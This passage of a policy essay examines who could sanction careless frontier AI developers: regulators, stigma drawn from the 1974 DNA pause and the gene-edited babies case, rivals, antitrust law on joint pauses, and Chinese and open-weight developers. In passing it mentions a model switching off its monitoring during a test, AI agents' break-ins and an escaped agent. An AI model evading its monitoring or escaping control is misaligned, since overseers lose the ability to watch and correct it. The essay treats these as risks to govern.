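| A journal or conference | Retract a paper about the test, but not a system card that the developer published itself |
| California's attorney general | Sue under SB 53 if the card made a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk |
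| The Federal Trade Commission | Act if the claim misled consumers about something that mattered to their choices |
| The Securities and Exchange Commission | Act if the claim misled investors about something important to them |
| The EU's AI Office | Demand the test data, and seek a fine if the developer supplied misleading information |
| An embedded evaluator | Notice the missing runs and report them as far as its agreement allows |

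California's law fits the offence best. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, which is similar to the exception for honest error. But the attorney general would have to show that a model switching off its monitoring amounts to a catastrophic risk, and the penalty would be small for a frontier developer. The AI Office could seek a much larger penalty, but it would first have to know what information to request.

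These authorities would mostly consider whether the developer misled somebody. They have no standing panel of AI researchers to judge whether the test itself was sound, so each would have to hire experts for the case. None would automatically secure the logs when an employee complained, so the developer might routinely delete them before an authority demanded them.

The auditor and board committee in the White House accord could secure the logs and hear the complaint, as a university panel does. But the committee would need to send its report to an outside body that could reopen the case, as the Office of Research Integrity can. Otherwise the company could settle with the manager and keep the matter private.

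The penalty could also copy the supervision plan from Mount Sinai. For three years, two outside researchers might check the developer's raw test results every quarter and read each system card before publication. This would cost the developer little money but would delay each release somewhat, which may matter more in a race. Unlike a fine, it would also make the next false report harder to produce.

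The academic timetable would be far too slow for AI developers, however. An inquiry and an investigation can take nine months before ORI begins its review, and a developer may have replaced the model twice by then. But a university must tell ORI immediately if a case puts public health or safety at risk, and it may warn that published data could be unreliable before deciding whether anyone is guilty. A similar rule would make the developer tell its customers and a regulator about the six missing runs within days, while the argument over the manager's intentions continued.

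## Can stigma stop a whole line of research?

Stigma makes an activity itself disreputable. When a scientist fakes data, by contrast, colleagues lose respect for the scientist but usually not for the subject. Stigma is easier to apply than a sanction for carelessness because outsiders only need to know who took part.

Stigma against one dangerous step might reward careful developers in a way that stigma against all AI work wouldn't, because they could leave out that step and carry on with everything else. Biologists have tried to put particular experiments off limits, as when they paused some work on DNA in 1974 and condemned the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018.

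### The pause of 1974

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, producing what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to work with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Part of his plan was to put the virus's genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by a former director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), describes how another biologist telephoned Berg in 1971 to object. Berg consulted more colleagues and postponed that part.

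By 1974, better methods let biologists copy DNA from almost any organism. That July, Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply by itself. The signers included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed much of the new technique and were among those with the most to gain from the work.

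The moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments lasted just over seven months. Berg (2004) wrote in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that everyone observed it. He isn't a neutral witness, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports the same.

Scientists had little to gain from breaking the pause in secret. Fredrickson points out that they chiefly want credit for a discovery, and that to get it they have to publish a full report for others to check. Anyone who had broken the pause would have had to disclose the breach to get that credit. An AI developer, however, can profit from a model that nobody outside the company knows about, for instance by using it to speed up research.

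### What replaced the pause

In February 1975, about 150 scientists from 13 countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Berg noticed that they acknowledged the risks of other people's experiments but not of their own, according to Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference*. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted the pause to end. On the third evening, lawyers described how courts and government agencies might get involved. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to reach an agreement of their own.

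The next morning they voted overwhelmingly to resume work with safeguards. Only four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, opposed the final statement. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of protection.

| Risk | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
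| Low | No pipetting by mouth, and safety cabinets for work that creates a fine spray |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, and microbes that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Air locks, showers on the way out, and microbes that have passed rigorous tests |

A few experiments stayed off limits, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs. The day after the conference, an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. NIH issued full guidelines in 1976, and the restrictions didn't loosen much until the end of 1978.

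The scientists had therefore made a few experiments unacceptable for a few months, until a powerful funder took over, but they had never made gene splicing itself disreputable. A pause of several years would have been much harder to keep, since one sponsor of the actual pause had turned against it within seven months. Watson later called the pause "a silly emotional response", according to Distillations.

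Money also began to matter more. Stanford applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, during the pause, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The following year, a University of California laboratory racing to copy the rat insulin gene used biological material that NIH hadn't yet certified. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that the breach created no hazard, but that a Harvard group doing similar work was taking much longer. The California laboratory repeated the experiment with approved material and announced its success in May, months before the breach became public.

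Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* covers that breach and a later experiment in which Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into patients in Israel and Italy. Cline had gone abroad without his university's approval, and he lost federal grants over it.

Berg himself doubted that the Asilomar approach would work as well for later controversies, partly because they involved much more economic self-interest.

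### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, revealed that he had edited the genes of embryos that became twin girls, saying he wanted to protect them from HIV. Scientists around the world called the experiment reckless, and more than 100 in China signed a statement condemning it. His university dismissed him within two months, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison for three years.

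He was shunned, and the court also punished him for illegal medical practice. But much of the criticism would have applied even if he had broken no law. Michigan Public's *The quest to create gene-edited babies gets a reboot* (2025) reports that scientists objected partly because gene editing was so new that nobody knew its full risks.

China then made it a crime to implant an edited embryo, with a maximum sentence of seven years, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *In his own words* (2024).

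No other scientist is publicly known to have brought an edited embryo to birth, although the Stanford law professor Henry Greely told the Financial Times that "hundreds, if not thousands," of scientists could have done it (*Jailed for gene-editing, a notorious scientist is not done yet*, 2026). This suggests that law and stigma together deterred people, though we can't tell from this case how much each contributed. Demand was also low, because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested instead.

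Soon after He Jiankui left prison in 2022, Chinese and American companies gave him money. Some people also offered to pay him to continue his work in countries with lax rules, but he declined. WIRED's *Baby Maker*, from 2026, reports that he has set up a laboratory in Beijing and is talking about editing embryos again, this time to prevent Alzheimer's disease. The law may have restrained him longer than his colleagues' contempt did. The Center for Genetics and Society quotes him telling another interviewer that the Chinese government had confiscated his passport.

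Others have since moved closer to the same line. Michigan Public reported that by August 2025 mainstream scientific organisations were encouraging careful basic research on editing embryos. Manhattan Genomics, a New York company, wants to correct harmful mutations in embryos, and its scientific contributors include a well-known fertility doctor and two biologists from a major primate research centre, according to *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos* by the Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group. In March 2026 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie launched another company, Origin Genomics, purely to advance this kind of research, according to the group's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*.

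Implanting an edited embryo is still illegal in nearly every country. But respectable scientists now openly prepare for the day it might be allowed, so the stigma prevents only the last step, implantation.

### What made restraint easier

Four conditions helped in at least one of these cases. Superintelligence clearly meets only one of them.

| Condition | Gene splicing, 1974–75 | Gene-edited babies | Superintelligence |
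|---|---|---|---|
| A clear line | Two types of experiment | Implanting an edited embryo | No agreed test of when a system crosses it |
| Few people able to cross it | A small group of leading laboratories | No, hundreds or more | A handful of developers |
| Little lost by waiting | Seven months' delay to some experiments | Most couples have an alternative | Possibly the lead in a huge market |
| An authority behind the norm | NIH, from the day after Asilomar | Bans in nearly every country | No ban, and a voluntary accord in the US |

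Having only a few developers to persuade is an advantage. Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips, whereas a lone scientist with a fertility clinic can edit an embryo. If all the leading developers came to see building superintelligence as shameful, few others could build it soon. But a few very rich companies may be harder to persuade than many scientists who depend on the same public funder.

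### Is superintelligence becoming disreputable?

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and kept under control, and the public firmly supports building it. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists signatories as different as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and the actor Stephen Fry. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

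The breadth of support is impressive, but the best-known signatories mostly had no superintelligence project to give up. In 1974, Berg's group asked others to stop experiments its own members wanted to do. The employees of frontier developers who signed a statement in July 2026 were closer to that position, but they asked for tools to pace AI research, not a ban. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) points out that Silicon Valley ignored an earlier letter from the same institute, which asked for a six-month halt to AI training in March 2023.

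Most Americans are uneasy about the race. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September poll of 2,140 adults. In it, 64%, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said it was developing too slowly. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes another September poll, in which 58% of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building superintelligence and 61% thought people would keep little or no control over it.

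These figures don't show a sudden turn against AI. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% already said the same in February, before that summer's break-ins by AI agents. The two polls offered slightly different answer choices, which could hide a small change, but the incidents clearly didn't change opinion about the pace by much.

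Public opinion of AI may be worsening in other ways. The share of Americans who say AI makes them angry rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year before.

But this disapproval hasn't yet become stigma. Nearly half of daily AI users told Rutgers they worry about it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Someone with that view might support limits on the pace of development without thinking less of a neighbour who works at OpenAI.

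The people whose respect matters most to developers show even less sign of shunning them. Trump invited the companies' leaders to the White House to sign an accord on making superintelligence safe, which implies that building it is a legitimate aim. Two months later, investors put $81 billion into Anthropic's share sale.

### Where researchers choose to work

Stigma would hurt developers most if talented researchers refused to join them, but there is little public data on whether this is happening. SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks careers, estimated in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Some may have preferred the company that seemed more careful, while others may have wanted shares in a company that was growing faster. Either way, they joined another competitor in the race, which people wouldn't do if they thought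 the race itself was shameful.

Inside the industry, social pressure may even discourage caution. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports research in which 82% of AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns, apparently because they feared for their reputations. Few AI workers build frontier models, so this is weak evidence about the leading developers, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if carelessness carried a stigma.

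### Why the stigma might not hold

Even if racing became disreputable, developers could argue about who was doing it. An embryo is either implanted or not, whereas AI improves gradually, and a model may be far better than people at mathematics but worse at running a business. Mousicos's voters were asked about AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything. Nobody can be sure before a training run whether the result will fit that description, and a company could say that its next model won't. A more concrete ban, such as one on training runs above a certain size, would be easier to check, but better methods might let a smaller run produce an equally dangerous model.

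Developers can also pay researchers extra to put up with disapproval. If 1,000 researchers each demanded an extra $1 million a year to do work that their friends despised, the total would be $1 billion a year, or about 1.5% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Stigma would slow the company down only if enough of the people it needed refused to work there at any salary.

Success also attracts admirers. He Jiankui had publicity videos ready when news of the twins broke, so he evidently expected praise, and even after prison he found people willing to fund him. AI developers have much more to be proud of. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for using AI to predict the shapes of proteins. A young researcher may see the race as dangerous and still want to join such work. Restraint in 1974 didn't require giving up such honours, as Berg still won a Nobel Prize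 in 1980.

### When careful people leave

Stigma could also make the race more dangerous by driving away the people most worried about it. A developer might have 100 researchers, 30 of them especially careful. If stigma makes half of the careful ones leave but only a tenth of the rest, 78 people remain, and the careful share falls from 30% to 19%. If the developer then fills the 22 vacancies with people who don't mind the stigma and aren't especially careful, the share falls to 15%, and the developer is back to its old size with fewer people who would object to a risky decision.

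Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. Jan Leike, who helped lead its work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and complained that safety had come second to products. OpenAI broke up the team, and Leike joined Anthropic. His move may have made Anthropic more careful, but it is unlikely to have done the same for OpenAI.

The gene-editing case also gives the argument some support. Better-qualified scientists held back, and the person who went ahead had "no expertise in gene editing", according to Kiran Musunuru, a specialist who spoke to the Associated Press (Fortune, 2023). A reckless AI developer with enough chips could harm many more people than the few children a reckless outsider could harm in biology.

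But staying can also do harm. Careful researchers help a developer build better models, and their presence can reassure the public even if managers ignore their advice. By resigning, they can warn outsiders, as Jacob Coxon did in September 2026, and they can then join organisations such as METR, which critics say has too few people to check on the developers. A careful person probably does more good by leaving if managers overrule them anyway and an evaluator needs their skills, and by staying if they can still delay a dangerous release and their replacement wouldn't try.

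## Who can punish a careless developer, and who is out of reach?

Rivals can judge whether a developer is careless better than customers or recruits can. They understand the technology, read the developer's safety documents closely and hire its former staff. A disaster would hurt them too. But they profit when the developer loses business, so others may doubt their complaints, and most of the punishments they could use have a serious drawback.

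| What a rival can do | What it pays | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Criticise in public | Little money, but more scrutiny of its own record | People discount a competitor's word |
| Withhold safety information | Whatever the other would have shared in return | The careless developer becomes more dangerous |
| Cut off access to its models | Lost sales | The other developer has models of its own |
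| Exclude it from an industry body | Influence over the offender | Only a member that values the body will mind |
| Resume racing | Money, and a greater risk of disaster | The pressure falls on careful developers too |

The best-known industry body is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that funds outside safety research and runs a voluntary scheme for sharing safety information. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and notes that few details of how the sharing works are public. Expulsion might embarrass one of these companies, but the Forum couldn't expel xAI or the Chinese developers, which weren't on the list.

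AI developers have cut off rivals' access to their models before, but for business reasons. In August 2025, WIRED reported that Anthropic had stopped OpenAI from using Claude because it thought OpenAI had broken its terms of service. Anthropic made an exception for safety testing, and that summer the two companies tested each other's public models for dangerous behaviour. The exception was sensible, because a developer that can't test its rivals' models has less evidence for criticising them.

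Even when punishing a careless developer is worthwhile, each rival may wait for another to act. Suppose three careful developers would each gain 10 if a fourth became more careful, and any one of them could bring this about but would lose 6 by doing so. A careful developer would act if it were the only one, but with three, each would rather gain the 10 and let another lose the 6. If they can't agree on who should act and all behave alike, each acts about 23% of the time in equilibrium, and there is a 46% chance that nobody does. If the one who acts would lose 12 instead, none will act alone, although together they would gain 30.

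Punishing a careless rival can easily set a developer back a lot. In Han and colleagues' race model, developers that punished a rival slowed themselves down too. The obvious solution is for several developers to share the burden, but competitors would have to agree to do so, and such an agreement may be illegal.

### What competition law allows

The main American law on such agreements is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead explains that courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output as illegal *per se*, without asking whether the agreement did any good. They judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

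A promise among developers to stop training for three months looks a lot like an agreement to limit output, and good intentions may not protect it from antitrust law. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the problem.

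A joint decision to punish a careless developer could count as a group boycott. In 1941, the Supreme Court ruled against dress designers who had jointly refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs, and it didn't matter whether the copying was unlawful. But in 1985, the court held that a buying cooperative's expulsion of a member isn't automatically illegal unless the cooperative has market power or controls something a business needs to compete. The Frontier Model Forum could probably expel a member under that rule. An agreement by all the leading developers to deny someone access to their models would be much riskier.

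The law restricts companies' separate decisions far less than their agreements. A company can generally choose whom it deals with and how fast it works, and Felstead notes that courts have refused to treat competitors as conspirators merely because they watch and match each other's behavior. Tit for tat is therefore legal as long as the companies don't agree to it. The same distinction applies to the promises in OpenAI's charter. OpenAI can decide by itself to stop competing with a careful rival, but it presumably needs the rival's consent to assist it.

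A conditional strategy works best when rivals know exactly what will trigger a response, but the more precisely a company says what it will do if others slow down, the more its statement resembles an offer to coordinate. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Valassis, which printed newspaper coupons, for using a call with investors to invite its competitor to end a price war. The FTC didn't need to show that the competitor had accepted.

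Private plaintiffs can also sue and normally recover three times their losses. On 21 September 2026, nine days after the heads of four developers endorsed pacing, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reported a suit claiming that the companies had coordinated to slow development, potentially harming paying subscribers. The public endorsements are weak evidence of an agreement, since they set no dates or amounts. But a lawsuit is expensive even for a company that wins, and this one gives developers a reason to avoid discussing pace with each other.

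Customers have much more legal freedom to boycott a developer than its competitors do. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protected a civil rights boycott of white merchants in Mississippi, even though the boycott was meant to hurt their business. People who organised to leave ChatGPT in February were in a far safer legal position than Anthropic and Google would be if they jointly refused to deal with OpenAI.

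### Four ways to pause together

In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed coordinated pausing. Under this scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, and other developers are told of the failure and pause work on similar models. Nobody resumes until the developers have studied the danger and met safety thresholds. Felstead describes four versions of the scheme and assesses the legal risk of each.

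| Version | Why developers pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Public pressure | Each decides for itself, without any commitment | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Agreement among developers | A contract requires it | High, because it probably limits output |
| Common auditor | Each has a separate contract with the same auditor | Uncertain, because one firm's failure still stops the others |
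| Law | A statute or regulator requires it | None for companies that comply |

The common auditor is a clever idea, but a court may decide that several developers' contracts with one auditor amount to an agreement among those developers. Felstead thinks objective tests and an independent auditor would at least give developers a plausible argument for being judged under the rule of reason.

Apart from legislation, the type of pause with the least legal risk relies on reputation, but it is also the easiest to ignore. It would work only if each developer believed that the public would notice if that developer kept training, and outsiders can't see whether a company has stopped an internal training run.

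A joint pause also gives a developer less reason to hide a bad test result. If it paused alone for three months, it would fall three months behind, but if its rivals pause too, it keeps its place. However, a joint pause hardly punishes the developer for building an unsafe model, since careful developers lose just as much time. A company that was falling behind might even welcome a failed test if the pause stopped the leaders.

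### The search for an exemption

Felstead doubts that most joint safety work breaks antitrust law. Testing one another's models or sharing incident reports would probably pass the rule of reason, but companies may still avoid such work because they can't be sure it's legal. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests.

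A pause is harder to fit into existing law. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 requires courts to judge research ventures by the rule of reason, and limits damages to the actual loss for ventures that notify the government. It probably covers joint safety tests, but it excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product. Felstead suggests a narrow amendment for pauses that have a specific safety trigger, a time limit and some form of review. A draft bill by the Law Reform Institute would copy a 2015 exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks. That would help developers warn one another about dangerous models, but it's unclear whether it would let them agree to stop building such models.

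Official guidance would be quicker than a new law. The Justice Department and the FTC had general guidelines on collaboration between competitors from 2000 until they withdrew them in December 2024. They could write new ones, or a company could describe a planned agreement to the department and get a letter stating whether it expects to object. Neither would bind private plaintiffs, and a later administration could reverse either one.

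A lawful joint pause became a serious political question in 2026. Felstead (2026) discussed the idea that June in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, after Anthropic had raised the possibility of a coordinated pause with verification. In a September essay, Amodei asked that rivals be allowed to coordinate a slower pace. Three days later, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while also lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic.

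Congress was less hostile to an antitrust exemption, at least for a while. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. The companies wanted a broader one, and Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* says they had approached Congress and federal regulators about it. By early December, no exemption was publicly known to be in force, and no official guidance covered a pause.

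For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether developers needed special protection to slow down together. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption, though many wanted guidance. The Chamber gave no count of the answers, so they show the range of opinion better than its balance. One respondent warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another thought the government should regulate frontier AI in advance, which would make an agreement among the companies unnecessary.

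### Does pacing protect the leaders?

Ferguson's suspicion makes economic sense. If the leading developers slow down together, each can spend less on research and sell its current models for longer, while customers wait for better ones. Their ranking also stays the same, which benefits whoever is ahead. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse", and the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* accuses Amodei of spreading fears that crush his competitors.

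Safety rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors even without an agreement. If audits and paperwork cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would bring in that much revenue in less than seven hours at its third-quarter rate, while a company with annual revenue of $100 million would spend half its revenue on them.

Amodei answers that the rules should spare smaller companies that aren't at the frontier, a point he stresses repeatedly, according to a commentary in Lawfare. This avoids the cost to most start-ups, but it doesn't help a small company that reaches the frontier, because the rules would start to apply just as it became a real threat to the leaders.

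Anthropic's decision to delay its own training run in November, without any exemption or any promise from its rivals, is also some evidence against the accusation that it is building a cartel. It doesn't settle the matter, since a company could accept a short delay to win support for rules that benefit it for years. But a rule can be worth having even if a company supports it for selfish reasons. Abuse is better prevented by having a public agency set limits that apply to every model above a given capability and expire unless the agency renews them. The companies then wouldn't need to discuss prices, customers or release dates with one another.

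Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, also prefers public rules. She called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" and wanted Congress to act (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

Critics of pacing often argue that it protects the leading American developers and also that it lets followers catch up. Both can't be true of the same follower, because limits help to keep a company behind if they bind it, and a company that escapes them gains on the leaders. Whether pacing protects the leaders or makes them lose their lead therefore depends largely on who escapes the limits.

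### Who doesn't feel the sanction

Chinese developers are the most important group out of reach. Most of their investors and staff, and many of their customers, are in China. An American graduate who refuses to work for a careless company has no effect on Moonshot or DeepSeek. When the American executives called for a slower pace in September, Berkowitz observed that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. The Chinese government can punish its own companies, but it may care about different risks and has its own reasons to want them to catch up.

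Some developers, including several Chinese ones, publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run or modify the models. OpenAI can withdraw or repair a product if angry customers stop paying for it, but a developer can't recall weights once they are public. People who use them for crime don't care about the developer's reputation. The developer may still care, because it hopes that businesses will adopt its next model or pay it for support, but a sanction can only influence what it publishes next.

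Companies far behind the leaders may have little to lose. Suppose a company is worth $2 billion if it is careful, but rushing out an untested model would give it a 10% chance of being worth $30 billion and a 90% chance of being worth nothing. The gamble is worth $3 billion on average, so the company takes it. A company worth $1.5 trillion would be foolish to stake everything on the same prize. Weaker developers also build less dangerous models, but this helps only temporarily if today's most capable systems are cheap to reproduce in a couple of years.

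### How long could the leaders wait?

The research group Epoch AI estimated early in 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Moonshot's best model was 12 points behind Anthropic's on Artificial Analysis's index in late October, though there is no reliable way to convert those points into months. Both comparisons use released models, so the true gap may be larger if American companies are holding back much stronger models than their Chinese rivals are.

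Suppose American developers lead Chinese developers by seven months and halve their speed, while the Chinese developers continue as before. The lead shrinks by half a month every month and lasts for 14 months. In that time the Americans make seven months' worth of progress, so they gain seven months for safety work. If they stop completely, the Chinese developers catch up after seven months, so the Americans gain the same amount. The extra time they can take before losing first place equals their lead, however they spread it out.

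A seven-month lead is enough for some useful measures. The AI Futures Project estimates that the waiting period Amodei wants would use up between half and about 70% of that lead by delaying the automation of nearly all white-collar work. But Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any lead the US has. The pause that the group favours is therefore partly meant to show China that the US is serious about a deal. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the US would resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race, while trying to slow China down.

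The calculation changes if Chinese developers depend on American progress, which they could do through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026, US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. An unnamed US official told Reuters in November that Washington considered this the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

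If half of the Chinese developers' progress came from copying American work, a cut to half speed by the Americans would slow the Chinese to three quarters of full speed, and the same seven-month lead would give 14 months of extra time. If copying accounted for a quarter of the progress, the lead would give just over nine months. Nobody outside these companies knows the real share. The estimate is also optimistic, because followers could at first keep learning from American models already on sale, and they might switch to original research once there was less to copy.

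Distillation also weakens the claim that slowing down would give China the lead, because a developer can catch up by copying but needs its own research to move ahead.

### Is caution spreading in China?

Moonshot gave some reason for hope in October 2026, when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The company gave up performance that some customers would have paid for. It was also about to publish the model's weights, which would have made safeguards added after training easy to remove.

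The sacrifice was modest, though. The previous model had scored only 33%, so the new one was still far better at hacking, and anyone with the weights can try to train the missing knowledge back in. Moonshot's motive is also unclear. The company may have been following American companies' example, reassuring foreign customers, or trying to avoid trouble with either government. And one developer's precaution against misuse is weak evidence about whether Chinese companies would slow the development of AI that can improve itself.

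Contact between the US and Chinese governments could help where reputation can't. A hotline for AI incidents gives each side a way to explain an escaped agent before the other mistakes it for an attack, but it doesn't let either side check whether the other is racing. Inspections would, and Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that in 1987 the US and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto missile sites. Missiles are easier to count than training runs, but the US and the Soviet Union had even less reason to trust each other than the US and China do.

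### When only some developers are exposed

Sanctions can reduce the danger even if they reach only some developers. Suppose the developers that depend on public trust create 80 units of risk and the others create 20. If sanctions halve the first figure, the total falls from 100 to 60. Some customers will move to the other developers, which may grow and become more dangerous, but the risk those developers create would have to triple to bring the total back to 100. These numbers are invented, but they fit a race in which the most capable models belong to companies with famous names, large corporate customers and many employees who could work elsewhere.

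The benefit shrinks as others catch up, and it may be limited even within the leading group. In Gan's model, near-total restraint by one of three developers achieved only about a quarter of what a common rule would.

Some unexposed developers are also easier to reach through the companies they depend on. A business that wants to use a Chinese open model often rents it from an American cloud provider, which cares about its reputation and can refuse to host a model that hasn't passed outside tests. The EU's AI Act applies to models offered in the EU wherever their developers are based, and its exemption for open models doesn't cover the most powerful ones. American limits on chip exports also affect Chinese developers, but they give companies no reason to be more careful because they apply to careful and careless ones alike.

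If customers and staff press the exposed developers to slow down a lot, those companies will resist once their lead is at risk. Precautions that barely slow them down are easier to insist on. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each company to name the person who can stop a model, say when that power took effect, publish how many decisions changed after somebody objected, and show that it has tested the stop. A developer could publish all this without revealing how its models work or losing any of its lead, so it couldn't plausibly cite competition with China as a reason to refuse.
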